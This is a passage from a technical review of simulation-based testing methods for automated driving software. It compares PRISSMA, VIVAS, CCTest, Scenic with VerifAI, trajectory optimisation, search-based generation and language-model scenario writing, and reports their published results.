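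The percentages belong to their time. The car ran a version of Apollo from January 2019, and LG stopped developing the simulator in 2022.

### Virtual traffic around a real car

PRISSMA's tests with Inria's automated Zoé reduce the gap between simulation and real driving by using a real car and simulating only the traffic. *Carrying Out the First Evaluation Test Campaign in a Controlled Environment*, by Régnier, Boudali and colleagues, describes three days of these tests in February 2023. The campaign produced many instructive incidents but few statistics, because the team changed the car's settings and the virtual vehicles' speeds between runs and had no accurate record of the true scene.

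The second campaign, from 12 to 16 February 2024, was better suited to measurement. Piperno, Dessaint and colleagues report in *Carrying Out the Second Evaluation Test Campaign in a Controlled Environment* that the team spent three days on calibration and then kept all settings constant for two days. They made 124 recordings, 20 to 22 per scenario.

| Scenario | Runs with a collision |
|---|---|
| An oncoming vehicle overtakes in the Zoé's lane | 30% |
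| A vehicle from the right fails to give way | 0% |
| A virtual pedestrian crosses in full view | 25% |
| A virtual pedestrian crosses from behind a bus | 25% |
| A pedestrian dummy crosses, with virtual traffic around it | 48% |

In another scenario, a vehicle approached fast from behind. The Zoé sometimes changed lanes in time and sometimes braked in front of the other vehicle and was hit.

The team had put the vehicle from the right on a collision course, but the Zoé stopped or swerved every time. A planned collision therefore may not happen once the car can react. The other rows show that the same scenario, with the same settings, can end with or without a collision on a real car.

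The dummy led to almost twice as many collisions as the virtual pedestrians. With about twenty runs each, the difference could be chance, but it might also suggest that virtual pedestrians make the test too easy. The dummy also moved differently, as it accelerated quickly to 6.5 km/h and stood in front of the car after two seconds.

Piperno and colleagues attribute much of the hard braking in the dummy tests to delays that build up between the first LiDAR measurement and the estimate of the pedestrian's speed. In three runs, these delays made the car brake too late. Simulation can easily hide this fault, because testers often make runs repeatable by having the simulator wait at every step until the software has finished. Slow processing then doesn't delay braking in the simulation.

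### The same roads, different results

Results can also differ between simulators. For the doctoral thesis *Testing Deep Learning Systems* at the University of Milano-Bicocca, Ali took 32,580 test roads from SensoDat, a public collection. The roads had already been run in the simulator BeamNG with its built-in driver, and the car stayed in its lane on 61 per cent of them. Ali converted the roads for a simpler simulator by Udacity, checked that their shape had not changed, and ran them with DAVE-2, a neural network that steers from camera images. In these runs, the car stayed in its lane on 98 per cent of the roads.

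The result is striking because BeamNG's driver knows the exact course of the road in advance, whereas DAVE-2 must infer it from images. However, the driver and the simulator changed together, so we cannot tell from this experiment how much each contributed. BeamNG models tyres and sliding in detail, while Udacity's simplified physics makes a car easier to control. The limit for counting a failure may also have changed. Ali counted a failure when the car's centre was more than 3 metres from the middle of a 6-metre lane. This is lenient, because a car 1.8 metres wide starts to cross the line at 2.1 metres. SensoDat's documentation does not state its limit. Ali estimates that a modest difference in the limit could explain 5 to 10 of the 37 percentage points.

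The computer used may also have affected the results. Among the thirteen batches of roads from one generator, Frenetic, all five that ran on Windows had lower pass rates than all eight that ran on macOS, although Ali describes the results on the two systems as nearly identical. The batches contained different roads, so this doesn't prove that the computer made the difference. Running the same batch on both systems would settle the question.

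Ali concludes that a road is critical only in combination with a particular driver, simulator and pass mark. Similarly, a label such as "collision" in a library of generated driving scenarios describes the intended outcome, which may not occur once driving software controls the car.

### Can a single measure certify a simulator?

Zhao and colleagues propose to judge a simulator by whether it gives the right estimate of risk. They call their measure risk estimation fidelity. Let θᵣ be the share of scenarios in which the car fails, as estimated from real driving, and θₛ the same share estimated from simulation. The tester chooses a tolerance ε and a small probability of error α. The simulator qualifies if

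Pr( |θₛ − θᵣ| ≤ ε ) ≥ 1 − α

In their invented example, a car has 17 near misses in 500 real scenarios (3.4 per cent) and 45 in 2,000 simulated ones (2.25 per cent). The tester wants a 95 per cent probability that the two estimates lie within 2 percentage points of each other. The calculated probability is only 83 per cent, so the simulator fails. Doubling the number of simulations raises it to 91 per cent. More simulation reduces random error but cannot remove bias, so the tester improves the simulator, obtains 58 near misses in 2,000 runs, and just passes.

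Running the approved simulator 50,000 times then gives a near-miss rate between 2.7 and 3.0 per cent in simulation. After widening this range by the tolerance on each side, Zhao and colleagues get 0.7 to 5.0 per cent for the real road, with 90 per cent confidence. But the 500 real scenarios alone give a range of 1.8 to 5.0 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence, so the simulations add almost nothing in this example. They would help only if the tolerance were much smaller, and certifying a smaller tolerance requires many more real scenarios.

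The measure also compares only totals, and Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that real and simulated tests with similar rates may reveal very different failures. In Fremont's track tests, for example, the simulation predicted 8 unsafe runs out of 23 and the track produced 6, but the prediction was wrong for 4 individual runs.

Generated suites face a more basic obstacle, because both estimates need scenarios in the proportions of real traffic.

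### Is the right kind of situation enough?

A defender of the grid can reply that none of this counts against an abstract scenario, which is meant to identify the right kind of situation, such as a pedestrian who steps out after the first car has passed and then hesitates. Somebody can add realistic speeds and distances later. The field already works in such stages. Zhao and colleagues list four levels of scenario, from a description in ordinary language to a version with exact values. Horel and colleagues suggest that their generated scenarios could serve as input for methods that search for the most critical parameter values.

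This reply is convincing for a car on a fixed path. The car's arrival time at the crossing point is known, so the translator can calculate when the pedestrian has to set off and restore a collision that smoothing has removed. It can also produce the near misses that the grid lacks, by replacing "in the next column" with a range of gaps from a few centimetres to several metres. The grid contributes the order of events and who hides whom.

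When driving software controls the car, refining a scenario requires a search for parameter values that produce the planned collision. Fremont and colleagues found no simple relation between their three parameters and the unsafe runs, so they needed more than a thousand simulations for one situation. If each of the 2,751 planned collisions needed only 50 trial runs of half a minute, the search would take 48 days on one computer. Some situations might never produce a collision because the car handles them well.

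Refinement also changes what the coverage figure means. Two test cases that differ only in whether the pedestrian pauses in the second or third round may become the same scenario once the translator adjusts the timing. Other test cases may turn out to be impossible, for example because no car can make the turn. A tester who refines a suite therefore has to measure coverage again on the runs the simulator performed.

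## How do other ways of generating scenarios from formal descriptions compare?

Like the pipeline from Inria and Toronto, VIVAS, a test framework from the Fondazione Bruno Kessler research institute in Trento, derives scenarios from a formal model and runs them in CARLA as behaviour trees. Unlike that pipeline, it lets driving software control the ego vehicle, and it already measures coverage on the simulated runs as well as on the model. Other methods start from braking distances, a program with random values, a list of constraints or a crash report.

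### VIVAS: scenarios from counterexamples

Goyal, Griggio and Tonetta (2025), in *System-level simulation-based verification of Autonomous Driving Systems with the VIVAS framework*, use a model checker's counterexamples to generate tests. They give the model checker the claim that a certain traffic situation cannot occur. The model checker refutes the claim with a counterexample, which is a run of the model that leads to the situation, and they use this run as the scenario.

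Their model describes three vehicles on a three-lane highway. It is symbolic, meaning that it consists of equations and inequalities instead of a list of states. Positions and speeds are real numbers, so the model has infinitely many states and no tool could list them all. Each step lasts one second, and the vehicles follow these rules:

- The ego vehicle stays in the middle lane and aims for 5 m/s. It brakes as hard as it can when it might otherwise hit the car ahead.
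- The two other cars accelerate, brake and change lanes freely, at up to 12 m/s. Each has to wait six seconds between lane changes.
- Cars in the same lane stay more than 7 metres apart, so the model contains no collisions.

The last rule is a major difference from the LNT models, in which a collision can be the target. In VIVAS, the model puts the cars in a tricky position, and a collision happens only if the simulated traffic departs from the model.

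To describe such positions, Goyal and colleagues divide the road around the ego vehicle into eight cells, with the direction of travel at the top:

```
1    2    3
4   ego   5
6    7    8
```

The front cells move forward as the ego vehicle's braking distance grows. At 5 m/s, the vehicle needs 2.7 metres to stop, and cell 1 covers the left lane from 9.7 to 23.7 metres ahead.

A situation consists of two arrangements of the other cars, one after the other. The model checker receives the claim that this never happens:

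not F ( car 1 in A₁ and car 2 in A₂ and X F ( car 1 in B₁ and car 2 in B₂ ) )

F means "at some point" and X means "in the next step". The letters A and B stand for cells in the first and second arrangement. Each of the two cars can be in any of eight cells in each arrangement, which gives 8⁴ = 4,096 possible situations, of which the researchers selected 144. They used symmetry to avoid near-duplicates, but merging situations that differ only by swapping the cars or mirroring the road would still leave over a thousand, so the selection also reflects their judgement of what is interesting. "Full coverage" refers only to these 144 situations.

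The model checker found a run for all 144 situations, 142 of them within 1,000 seconds each and the other two within 1,300. It returns only one run per situation, whereas TESTOR's test suite covers every transition by which a run can reach its target. If two cars can cut in front of the ego vehicle in several ways, VIVAS tests only the one the model checker finds.

### Running the scenarios with AI drivers

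A translator turns each run into one behaviour tree per surrounding car. A tree might have its car drive at 3 m/s for 2.6 metres, change lanes over the next 9 metres and then stand still for a second. The trees run in parallel, but unlike those of Horel and colleagues, they have no common rounds to resynchronise the cars.

VIVAS can draw concrete values from ranges, either at random or by Bayesian optimisation, which uses earlier results to choose the next value. For example, "dusk" can become any time between 16:00 and 22:00. The highway experiment used fixed values instead. It combined four kinds of weather and light with three starting positions, with the other cars 4 metres behind the ego vehicle, level with it or 4 metres ahead. This produced 12 scenarios for each situation and 1,728 in total.

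Four AI driving agents that ranked in the top six of CARLA's public leaderboard, InterFuser, TCP, TF++ and LAV, each drove all 1,728 scenarios. They received a destination 200 metres ahead and decided how to drive using camera images and, except for TCP, LiDAR data. At five to ten minutes per simulation, each agent needed about 6 to 12 days of computing.

After each run, a monitor checks the recorded data to see whether the car met its requirements, which were to reach the destination and not to hit a car in front. It also checks whether the intended situation occurred.

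| | Requirements met | Requirement violated |
|---|---|---|
| Intended situation occurred | The test passes. | The test fails in the situation it was designed for. |
| Intended situation did not occur | The car drove well in an unexpected situation, and the model may need refining. | The car failed in an unexpected situation, and the model may be too imprecise. |

Unlike the verdicts in the pipeline from Inria and Toronto, these outcomes also include an assessment of the driving. Because the monitor does not rely on the model of the ego vehicle, it can still assess the driving correctly if an AI agent behaves differently from that model, though the intended situation may not occur.

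The table shows the results. A situation counts as realised if it occurred in at least one of its 12 scenarios.

| Agent | Situations realised, of 144 | Realised with a crash | Runs that realised their situation, of 1,728 | Runs with a crash | Runs that missed the destination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InterFuser | 90 | 32 | 816 | 253 | 229 |
| TF++ | 86 | 24 | 610 | 228 | 230 |
| TCP | 64 | 1 | 235 | 19 | 1,020 |
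| LAV | 35 | 5 | 231 | 222 | 743 |

Only 27 per cent of runs produced the intended situation, even though the monitor enlarged each cell by 3 metres at both ends to allow for the length of the cars. Goyal and colleagues give two main reasons. First, the agents' speed varied by up to 1 m/s either way, while the other cars drove fixed distances wherever the ego vehicle was. Second, CARLA's cars accelerated and braked much harder than those in the model, and some of the surrounding cars hit each other while changing lanes. Making the other cars react to the ego vehicle's position would help, but ScenarioRunner lacked the commands for this.

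TCP shows why the monitor needs both requirements. It had by far the fewest crashes, but only because it stopped whenever another car approached in the next lane.

One of InterFuser's crashes happened at night in the rain. One car started ahead on the left and another alongside on the right, and both moved into InterFuser's lane. InterFuser detected the first car correctly but kept accelerating as the second cut in, and it braked only after the impact. The same situation caused no crash in the other three kinds of weather.

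Overall, however, weather made little difference to InterFuser, which had between 55 and 69 crashes in each set of 432 runs. The other cars' starting position mattered much more. InterFuser crashed in 160 of 576 runs when they started 4 metres behind it, and in 38 of 576 when they started 4 metres ahead. A model that specifies only the order of events would not capture this difference.

The model checker's contribution to finding the crashes is less clear. Across all four agents, 9.8 per cent of the runs that realised their situation included a crash, compared with 10.7 per cent of the runs that did not. These figures are hard to compare because a crash can itself prevent the second arrangement. Running the agents in random traffic as well would give a better answer, but the experiment did not include such runs.

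### Calculating the critical moment

Critical-configuration testing (CCTest) calculates the distances and speeds at which a driving decision is most difficult and starts the simulation there, rather than searching through sequences of moves.

In *Rigorous Simulation-based Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems*, Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2024) argue that it is enough to test a car in a few local situations. A car's safety depends on the type of road or junction, on what is visible, and on the traffic rules, which make each driver responsible only for certain conflicts. At a junction, the vehicles that matter are the next one ahead and the first one arriving from the side. They cite a proof that if a car drives safely and legally through each local situation, it also does so over the whole route. The tests therefore cover only merging, changing lanes, and crossing a junction with a yield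 sign or traffic lights.

In each of these manoeuvres, the car first approaches with caution and then has to decide whether to go. Three functions describe what it is physically capable of:

- B(v) is the distance it needs to brake from speed v to a standstill.
- AT(v, x) is the time it needs to cover distance x while accelerating from speed v.
- AV(v, x) is the speed it has reached by then.

Suppose the ego vehicle is approaching a main road at speed vₑ and is xₑ metres from the merging point. Another car is arriving on the main road, xₐ metres from that point, and a third is standing x_f metres beyond it. In the worst case, the arriving car drives at the speed limit L. The conditions are:

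stopping is safe if  B(vₑ) ≤ xₑ

going is safe if  L × AT(vₑ, xₑ) + B(L) ≤ xₐ  and  B(AV(vₑ, xₑ)) ≤ x_f

The first condition for going is that the arriving car has enough room to brake after the ego vehicle pulls out. The second is that the ego vehicle has enough room to stop behind the stationary car. A test case is critical when these distances are barely large enough.

For example, InterFuser's measured stopping distance at 4 m/s is 1.9 metres, so the test starts it that far from the merging point. If it goes, it reaches that point in just under 0.4 seconds. Another car approaching at 5 m/s covers 1.9 metres in that time and needs another 2.3 metres to stop, so InterFuser can merge safely if the other car is at least 4.2 metres away.

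CCTest explores distances around this value and looks more closely wherever the car switches from waiting to going. When the arriving car was 7.5 metres away and the road ahead was clear for at least 40 metres, InterFuser pulled out and the arriving car hit it in 64 of 65 runs. Either waiting or merging at full acceleration would have been safe. When the arriving car was at least 10 metres away, all but one of the merges were safe.

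A collision in these tests always means that an autopilot has failed, because the starting position allows a safe response and an autopilot also controls the arriving car. In CARLA's leaderboard tests, by contrast, the surrounding vehicles are scripted, and a car can be left with no way to avoid a collision. A conformance model of the driver would need a rule for telling avoidable collisions from unavoidable ones, and the same inequalities could supply it.

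### What CCTest found

In 2024, Li and colleagues tested Apollo, Autoware and the built-in autopilots of the simulators CARLA and LGSVL. They recorded a defect in 3,962 of 14,506 test cases, or 27 per cent.

| Manoeuvre | Test cases | With a defect | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merging | 4,687 | 781 | 17% |
| Changing lanes | 5,967 | 1,282 | 21% |
| Crossing with a yield sign | 3,622 | 1,819 | 50% |
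| Crossing with traffic lights | 230 | 80 | 35% |

These percentages don't show how often the autopilots would fail in traffic, because the test cases concentrate on the hardest moments. Many of the defects may also have the same cause. In most of its traffic-light tests, for example, LGSVL's autopilot started to cross on green, braked when the light turned yellow, and stopped in the middle of the junction. Autoware never changed lanes, so the tests found no lane-change defects in it.

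In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Four End-to-End AI Autopilots Using CCTest*, Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025) repeated the tests with InterFuser, MILE, Transfuser and LMDrive. These autopilots use neural networks to turn sensor data directly into a path or control commands, and nobody has documented how hard they brake. The researchers therefore measured it by varying the distance to an obstacle until they found the shortest one at which the car stopped in time. They ran each test five times because CARLA can produce different sensor data for the same scene.

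All four had accidents or other failures. Some of these failures, such as leaving the road or the planned route, had not occurred with the older autopilots. LMDrive, which contains a large language model, often turned right at junctions when its route led straight ahead, and sometimes drove onto the pavement. The autopilots' top speeds were only 4 to 6.5 m/s, which may have hidden further faults.

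InterFuser and MILE passed most of CCTest's critical traffic-light cases by never stopping, because they usually cleared the junction in time when the light changed to yellow. In a separate test, both drove through a light that was already red. Li and colleagues acknowledge that CCTest can miss such simple faults because it tests only critical configurations.

The claim that a few hard tests can replace many easy ones assumes, much like DGITM's "severity envelope", that an autopilot that passes a difficult case will also pass an easier one. All four AI autopilots violated this assumption in at least one manoeuvre, as did Apollo, alone among the four older autopilots. InterFuser, for instance, merged safely in all five runs with a stationary car 200 metres beyond the merging point, but had an accident in one of five when the car was 240 metres beyond it. Testers of AI drivers therefore still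 need the easier variations. A generator such as TESTOR or VIVAS can supply these in the right order, but without CCTest's precise distances.

### Scenic and VerifAI

Scenic, the language used in the 2020 track experiment, lets an engineer write a scenario as a program in which values can be ranges or probability distributions. Each run of the program draws new values. *An LLM-driven Scenario Generation Pipeline Using an Extended Scenic DSL* (Safa, Jiang and Zheng, 2026) describes a template for CARLA in which a speed of 10 m/s becomes a range from 8 to 12 m/s.

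VerifAI is a toolkit for testing systems that contain AI. It takes values from a Scenic program, runs the simulation and checks whether the run satisfies a formal property. It can also use the results to search for a violation. For example, an engineer might write this scenario, in simplified notation:

```
car:         speed between 8 and 12 m/s
pedestrian:  steps out between 15 and 20 m ahead of the car
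property:    the car stops before it reaches the pedestrian
```

Suppose the car reacts after one second and then brakes at 7 m/s². A search could proceed as follows:

| Run | Speed | Distance to pedestrian | Distance needed to stop | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 m/s | 20 m | 12.6 m | 7.4 m |
| 2 | 10 m/s | 18 m | 17.1 m | 0.9 m |
| 3 | 11 m/s | 17 m | 19.6 m | −2.6 m: collision |

The second run came closer to a collision than the first, so the search continued in the same direction. Purely random sampling would not use the margins and would find a bad combination only by chance.

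The search varies numbers within a situation the engineer has already thought of. Goyal and colleagues see this as the main difference from VIVAS, which generates new sequences of lane changes. The two approaches can be combined, and the group has a prototype that links VIVAS to Scenic.

Sampling can have its own coverage measures. Paracosm, a similar programming tool described by Goyal and colleagues, uses two. For parameters with a few fixed values, it checks whether every group of k parameters has taken every possible combination of values, for a given k. For continuous parameters, it measures dispersion, roughly the size of the largest gap between the tested values. Neither measure covers events that the engineer left out of the program.

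### Letting a solver calculate the trajectories

Scenarios from a grid model still need distances in metres, times in seconds and realistic accelerations. Klischat and Althoff (2020) used an optimisation program to calculate these in *Synthesizing Traffic Scenarios from Formal Specifications for Testing Automated Vehicles*. The engineer provides a map and a sequence of scenes, each with conditions on the vehicles' lanes and order. The program then calculates a trajectory for every vehicle or reports that none exists.

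In one example, car A is following car B in the right lane, and car C is in the left lane. A has to move into the left lane, in front of C.

| Scene | A's lane | Required order |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | A behind B |
| 2 | right or left | A behind B, C behind A |
| 3 | left | C behind A |

The specification does not fix when each scene begins. For every quarter of a second, the solver chooses each car's position, speed and acceleration, together with a variable α for each scene that is 1 while the scene is active and 0 otherwise. A condition such as "C behind A" should apply only during its own scene, so the program writes it as:

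(position of A) − (position of C) > r − M × (1 − α)

Here r is the safety distance and M is a very large number. With r = 5 metres and M = 1,000, an active scene requires a gap of more than 5 metres. When the scene is inactive, the gap only has to exceed −995 metres, which it always does. The solver returns the solution that minimises an objective function, which in this study favoured smooth, efficient driving. A second step calculates the sideways motion.

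Klischat and Althoff generated many specifications by starting from one scene and trying every permitted next step. On a highway where two lanes merge, the solver produced scenarios for 71 of 120 specifications in an average of 0.21 seconds each. Most of the others required an overtaking manoeuvre that the vehicles could not finish within the 8.5 seconds allowed. At a T-junction with six vehicles, the solver produced scenarios for all 557 specifications in an average of 2.29 seconds each.

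The grid pipeline lacks this feasibility check, so an impossible turn shows up only in the simulator. The check can be no more accurate than the solver's simplified vehicle model, which limits acceleration but does not represent tyres or steering in detail.

To test driving software, the engineer includes an ego vehicle in the specification and deletes it from the finished scenario. The software then drives in place of the ego vehicle while the other vehicles follow their calculated trajectories. If the software drives differently from the deleted vehicle, the planned scenes may not occur, as can also happen in VIVAS. Klischat and Althoff suggested extending the method so that the surrounding vehicles adapt to the ego vehicle's actions.

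### Search and learning

Many test generators search directly for bad outcomes, without a formal description of the whole scenario. They score each simulated run, for example by how close the car came to a pedestrian, and use the score to choose the next one. Evolutionary search keeps the most dangerous runs, changes them slightly and tries again. Reinforcement learning trains a program to make changes that earn a high score. Safa and colleagues give OpenSBT and RIGAA as examples of tools that connect such methods to simulators.

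Search handles continuous values well and uses feedback from the software under test, which helps when a fault appears only in a narrow range. CCTest found such a case with LGSVL's autopilot. When the autopilot approached a yield sign at 10 m/s, the cars collided if the arriving car started 42.5 metres from the crossing area, but not if it started at 41.9 or 43.1 metres. A distance chosen at random between 0 and 320 metres would fall between those last two values less than once in 250 attempts. A search that measures how close the two cars come could be guided towards the collision.

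Other methods learn from recorded traffic. Klischat and Althoff describe one that fits a statistical model to a database of scenarios and samples new ones from it, and others that oversample rare events. These methods are better suited than a formal model to reproducing the proportions of real traffic, but they need large amounts of data.

None of these methods can guarantee that it has missed nothing. If a search finds no collision, there may be none to find, or the search may have kept returning to the same part of the parameter space. An exhaustive generator, by contrast, can establish that its model contains no way to reach the target. Klischat and Althoff note that methods which try to make driving software violate a formula do not ensure that the surrounding vehicles behave as the test assumes. For example, a search rewarded for collisions may make another car drive into the ego vehicle.

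### Language models as scenario writers

Writing a formal scenario takes expertise, and researchers have begun to give this work to large language models. *David vs. Goliath* (Bauerfeind, 2025) provides 146 pairs of descriptions and Scenic programs, with 30 test cases for comparing models, and finds that medium-sized open models are a viable, cheaper option. *Chat2Scenic* (2026) has the model generate in repeated rounds and supplies it with retrieved reference material. *ScenicRules* (2026) turns collision reports into Scenic programs and reports that most of the programs follow the language's structure, with minor errors in complicated spatial relations and behaviours.

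Safa and colleagues started from US crash reports, which combine a written summary with a sketch. Their pipeline has four steps:

1. The language model GPT-4o mini reads the summary, the sketch and the relevant traffic rules. It fills in a fixed form with the weather, the road, the vehicles and the rules that were broken.
2. The same model compares the form with the report and corrects any inconsistencies.
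3. An ordinary program inserts the answers into a Scenic template. It uses default values for missing details, such as a speed of 10 m/s.
4. CARLA runs the scenario with Autoware driving the ego vehicle, and a monitor checks 11 Californian traffic rules.

The form and the template prevent most programming errors because the language model never writes Scenic code. A valid program can still describe the wrong crash, so the researchers also compared 50 of the forms with versions written by hand. The descriptions of weather and roads were all correct, as were 97 per cent of the entries for vehicles and 98 per cent of those for broken rules. The errors came mainly from ambiguous arrows in the sketches and vague legal wording. GPT-4o mini is a small model from 2024, so current models would probably make fewer mistakes.

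The pipeline then produced 2,000 random variations of each scenario it tested. Two people compared a sample of 20 with the original reports. For two of the scenarios, more than 80 per cent of their ratings were "match", the highest of four grades. They also counted the rule violations in six scenarios. Both agreed with the automatic count in four, and in the other two, one person counted one violation fewer.

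This is good evidence that the scenarios resemble the reports, but weak evidence about how well Autoware drives. In one scenario, a vehicle has to enter a T-junction without stopping because the report described a brake failure. A violation in that scenario reproduces the crash, whereas a CCTest failure shows that the software missed a safe option.

A language model could also write an LNT model or a test purpose, and the existing CADP tools could check the result. Someone would still have to check that the LNT model describes the intended street, because TESTOR would cover every transition even if the model were wrong.

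### The methods side by side

The first row of the table describes the pipeline that produced the 9,700 scenarios of 2022.

| Method | How the tester states the target | Who drives the ego vehicle | Coverage | How values become concrete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test purposes with TESTOR | An automaton that accepts the target situation | A behaviour tree, on a fixed path | Every transition from which the target is still reachable | A translator sets the scale, and controllers smooth the motion |
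| VIVAS | A formula claiming that the situation cannot occur | An AI driving agent | One model run for each selected situation, checked again after simulation | A translator, with sampled or preset weather and starting positions |
| CCTest | Inequalities between distances and speeds | The autopilot under test | Values around the critical point in four manoeuvres | Calculation from the vehicle's braking and acceleration |
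| Scenic with VerifAI | A program with ranges, and a property to violate | Usually driving software | Samples from one kind of scenario | Random sampling or search |
| Optimisation (Munich) | A sequence of scenes with conditions on lanes and order | Driving software, in place of a deleted vehicle | One scenario for each feasible specification | A solver calculates the trajectories |
| Search and learning | A score for dangerous runs, or recorded traffic to imitate | Usually driving software | No guarantee | The results of earlier runs, or a statistical model |
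| Language model with Scenic | A crash report | Autoware | Random variations of each report | A template with ranges and default values |
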